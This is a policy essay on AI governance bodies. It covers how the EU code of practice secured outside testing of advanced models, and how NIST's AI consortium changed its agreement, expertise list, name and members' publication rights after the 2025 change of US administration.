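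The drafters supplied much of the code's content, including the requirement for outside testing. Virkkunen described testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act's article on these models requires developers to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but only the code specifies that outsiders must take part. The AI Office is therefore using its legal powers to ask about a practice that the drafters spelled out and that industry bodies had resisted.

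The code will have reached step 4 if it has led developers to give outside testers more access, which nobody has shown yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing safety practices, so some developers may already have been using outside testers.

The participants' contribution is the hardest to measure. Oliver and colleagues said feedback had led to substantial changes, and the protests over fundamental rights probably helped bring about the partial reversal in the final text. The best-documented link between a request and a change still involves Google and Microsoft's request about discrimination. The code therefore reaches step 3, though outsiders can trace the companies' contribution only because someone leaked their papers.

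The pressure to weaken the text came more from the need for signatures than from the number of participants. The drafters could ignore objections, and they kept at least one requirement that industry disliked. But a civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if developers didn't sign it, so the drafters had to offer developers enough to make signing worthwhile. Google had cast doubt on its participation, and Meta had said that it would not sign without significant changes. After the third draft's concessions, Google signed and Meta still refused. The largest developers could not escape the law, but they could threaten to reject the code, which gave them leverage that no university or charity had.

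The US consortium could contribute to binding rules in the same way, but NIST can't make that happen by admitting more members. Congress would first have to impose a duty on developers and let them meet it by following NIST's guidance. The members could then keep commenting on drafts much as they do now, and a developer that ignored the finished guidance would have to prove to a regulator that its own method was as good.

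## What happens when the convening government changes its priorities

Neither NIST's guidance nor the consortium's safety mission was backed by binding law. The mission came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. NIST kept the consortium but changed its agreement, its name, the expertise it sought and what its members could say in public. The members' contract let NIST remove any that refused to sign the revised agreement, so it did not have to persuade them.

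### The rewritten agreement

NIST gave members a rewritten agreement in March 2025, about two months after the inauguration. The new version dropped mentions of AI fairness, safety and "responsible AI", according to the Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), which is based on a copy of the document. NIST now wanted scientists to concentrate on "reducing ideological bias" in a way that would "enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The article describes the document as an appeal for collaboration with outside researchers and doesn't name the consortium, but the wording fits the consortium's 2023 agreement, which listed safety, responsible AI and fairness among the kinds of expertise sought.

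Alondra Nelson, who was acting head of the White House science office under Biden, told the Associated Press that worrying about ideological bias meant recognising algorithmic bias, which researchers had studied for years. She doubted the two camps would work together, because politicians would treat the two kinds of bias as separate problems.

Nelson has a good point about measurement. To test whether a chatbot scores job applicants fairly by race, a tester could take 500 CVs, make two copies of each that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race, and compare the scores. To test for ideological bias, she could instead vary whether the applicant volunteered for the Republicans or the Democrats. The statistics are the same, so a team that had built the first test could probably build the second within days. But the choice of which detail to vary determines whom the test protects,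 and a new administration had just changed that choice.

Members had good reason not to object. In the same month, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all belonged to the consortium. The committee was investigating past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb "harmful and biased outputs". Its chairman, Jim Jordan, wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" the companies to censor lawful speech. If any of the five had complained about the deletion of fairness, it would have been defending the kind of work that Congress was investigating. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they agreed with the change.

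The new instructions also risked making NIST look political. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, although NIST had long protected its reputation for being apolitical. NIST needs that reputation more than a regulator would, because firms can ignore its guidance. A company has less reason to build its procedures around the recommended tests if it expects them to change after every election.

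### A quiet year

The consortium kept working after NIST rewrote the agreement. It held its workshop on monitoring that April or May, and the resulting report still included a category for AI's wider effects on people. There was little public news of the consortium for about a year after the workshop.

Staff cuts and a reorganisation could both explain the silence. Fortune (2025) had reported in February that cuts threatened the testing centre, and NIST may not have had enough people to run task groups. In June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the centre, the AI Safety Institute, into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" body (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The AI Safety Institute Consortium kept its name for almost a year afterwards, although the institute no longer existed.

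In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended using the consortium to work with industry on a science of measurement that would promote AI's development. FedScoop traces the consortium's new name and scope to that recommendation. The consortium's current membership application page dates from December 2025, so NIST was probably preparing the relaunch by then.

NIST has described the quiet period in two ways. In the Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026, it called the consortium's research activities "ongoing" (NIST, 2026). Two months later, it told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that most of the work had stopped. Both statements could be true if a few members had carried on.

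### What NIST no longer asks for

In its May 2026 notice, NIST replaces Biden's order as the consortium's legal basis with Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025, the AI Action Plan and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The 2020 Act is a statute, so a president cannot revoke it. It directs NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI and for testing AI systems for bias. Removing the word "fairness" from an agreement doesn't remove that duty, but the Act doesn't require NIST to use the consortium to fulfill it.

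The invitation to join has changed too. In 2023 NIST invited organisations "interested in AI safety" and wanted members to help show the way to "safe and trustworthy AI". By October 2026 it was inviting "all interested organizations" and wanted members' models and data to support the development of AI systems, without describing those systems as safe or trustworthy.

When NIST announced the relaunch, it also said that the consortium would promote the use of American AI technology. This could conflict with testing. A foreign hospital considering an American model wants to know the model's faults, but a body that promotes the model has a reason to play them down. Tech Policy Press made a similar complaint about the testing centre, whose new mission includes ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards", though it conceded that it would be naive to think the original institute had served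 no such purpose.

The lists of expertise show the change most precisely. The 2023 agreement listed 17 areas, and NIST's page of October 2026 lists 11. Ten areas are on both lists, including data documentation, testing methods, governance and workforce skills, and security vulnerabilities is the only new one. The table matches each of the seven areas that NIST dropped with the closest subject still in its plans for the consortium. These matches are a matter of judgement.

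| Expertise dropped | Closest remaining subject |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Chemical and biological security |
| AI red-teaming | Security vulnerabilities |
| Trustworthy AI | Testing whether a system meets its design requirements |
| Socio-technical methods (studying a system together with its users) | The tool kit for assessing risks and impacts |
| Responsible AI | None evident |
| AI fairness | None evident |
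| Human-AI teaming and interaction | None evident |

Some of the dropped work could continue under another name. A red-teamer who tricks a chatbot into revealing a password has found a security vulnerability. But red-teaming also uncovers harms that involve no attack, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's eating disorder, and the term "security vulnerabilities" doesn't obviously cover those.

The loss of human-AI interaction is the strangest, because this was the very subject that the 2025 monitoring workshops had brought to NIST's attention.

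The changes also affect some members much more than others. A cloud company can contribute to nearly everything on the new list, but there will be less work for Taraaz, which had offered human rights assessments, and for UnidosUS, which wanted a voice for the communities that AI affects.

The list of expertise doesn't fully reflect the actual work, though. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, according to a commentary from the think tank Brookings that likened the administration's approach to censorship. Yet the consortium's task group with IARPA is still looking for solutions to misinformation, because the intelligence agencies want their analysts to be able to rely on language models.

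According to PolicyRisk's summary, two older subjects also remain on the notice's wider list of focus areas: authenticating digital content, which continues part of the work of a 2024 working group, and monitoring systems after their release. Neither had its own task group in May 2026.

### Still the NIST AI Consortium

NIST now mostly calls AI "super intelligence" on its web pages, which makes the change of mission look bigger than it was. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their websites, reports and other communications. By the next day NIST had updated its general page on AI, which was first published in 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*.

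The order changes only the wording. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it defines "super intelligence" as the technologies that existing law calls artificial intelligence. Outside the government, the term usually means a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at everything. When NIST asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", it still means measuring ordinary AI systems, as it did in 2023.

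NIST still called it the NIST AI Consortium when it updated the joining page on 20 October, three weeks after the order. Agencies do not have to revise existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so members' agreements can keep the old term.

### Sign or leave

NIST could give the consortium a new direction because clause 6.1 of the December 2023 general terms lets it end the membership of any organisation that does not sign an amendment. Members who decline can't insist on keeping the terms they joined under.

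One sensible reason for such a clause is that joint research needs a single set of rules on ownership and publication. If 290 members had each negotiated their own terms, nobody would know which rules applied to a shared result. Without clause 6.1, a single member could also have blocked an improvement that everyone else wanted.

But the clause treats correcting a rule on data storage the same as replacing the mission. It also leaves each member to decide alone whether to sign. A charity that refuses loses its contact with NIST's staff, and the consortium carries on with 289 members. If 50 universities and charities refused together, NIST would have to respond, but each would first need to know that the others would refuse too.

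NIST has been inconsistent about how strictly it would apply the rule. Its press release says existing members "must" sign the 2026 amendment, while the Federal Register notice says only that they "may be asked" to. Neither document says what would happen to a member that asked for different wording.

Outsiders can't tell how many members left over the changes. NIST did not report how many signed the amendments, declined them or withdrew, either when it relaunched the consortium in May or when it answered members' questions in July. It sent the amendments to all original members "with active CRADAs", which may mean that some agreements had already ended. NIST's latest total, "more than 280", is too vague to show how many members left.

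A current list of members would help, since anyone could compare it with the February 2024 list, but a missing name would not prove that an organisation left in protest. NIST's July guidance deals with misspelt names, mergers, and amendments that may have gone to an inbox nobody had checked, so some organisations could have dropped out by accident. A resignation letter or a public statement from a former member would be much better evidence.

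### One approved paragraph

Members also have less freedom to explain themselves than they had in 2024. Under clause 7.5 of the original terms, NIST offered them a pre-approved text about the consortium that they could use without asking permission. Members wrote much more than that, and NIST published many of their statements itself.

The amended agreement makes a previously approved paragraph the only text members may use to describe their work with NIST. It states that the member is working with NIST on a measurement science to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any. In its July 2026 guidance, NIST warned that it would "take appropriate action" against members that went beyond this text, but did not specify what action. NIST's public affairs office clears members' opinion pieces.

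The limits do solve one problem, since a customer who reads the new paragraph can no longer mistake membership for a government endorsement.

But a narrower rule would have been enough. NIST could have banned members from using the consortium in advertising and left them free to discuss its work. Under the actual rule, a university that wants to write "we think the consortium should study fairness again" seems to need clearance from the agency it is criticising. An organisation that refused the amendment would presumably not be bound by the new limits, so members may have to leave before they can complain freely.

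### Whose purposes the consortium serves

Critics can fairly say that NIST used the members' names for a different project from the one they had agreed to support. NIST collected the launch statements for a body whose purpose was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". When it relaunched the consortium in 2026, it described the same organisations as having come together to develop guidelines and standards for "AI measurement". The description isn't false, because measurement had always been part of the work. But someone who read only that announcement could learn only from the consortium's old name that more than 280 organisations had joined a body devoted to safety.

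This criticism applies less to organisations that join in 2026, because NIST tells applicants on the joining page that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities".

Supporters can reply that an elected government should set the priorities of a government agency. Biden gave the consortium its safety mission by executive order, and voters then chose a president who wanted something else. On this view, Amazon, a bank and a few universities should not be able to overrule him because they had signed a research contract first. Congress could have written a mission into law that would survive an election, as many members asked in 2024, but it had not done so by the time Trump took office.

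This is a strong defence of NIST's right to change course, but it undermines the argument that broad membership makes the guidance legitimate. If members accept the guidance because they had a say in it, that reason no longer applies when the government changes the priorities and tells them to sign or leave. The guidance then has only the ordinary legitimacy of an elected government, which it would have had without the consortium.

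Supporters also point out that the network survived. NIST restarted the group on chemical and biological security, and when the government wanted advice on AI incidents in the autumn of 2026, consortium members were available to comment on the October practices. Keeping the members doesn't seem to have saved much time, though. In 2023 and 2024, NIST took 14 weeks to go from its first call for members to the launch. It scheduled the restart for August 2026, nine to thirteen weeks after the relaunch notice, even though most of the members had already joined. The greater benefit may be that NIST did not have to find out whether hundreds of organisations would answer a second call.

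Work that companies have already adopted is much safer from a change of government. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, devised a scale of skin tones that Google uses to make its image tools work better for darker-skinned people. He told the Associated Press that he wasn't worried about the scale, because it was already built into dozens of products, but that he feared for the funding of similar projects. The scale did not come from the consortium, which, as far as the public record shows, had nothing comparable in use by January 2025. Its unfinished work therefore depended on what the new administration wanted.

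The rule that only the consortium as a whole could publish results made this worse. If a new administration loses interest in a subject, finished work on it may never be published, and the members who did it may not be free to release it themselves. NIST could help by making a small change to the contract, letting members publish their own results if the consortium had not done so within a year, except for dangerous material such as work on biological weapons. A later government could still end the research, but the public would have access to most of what members had already learned.
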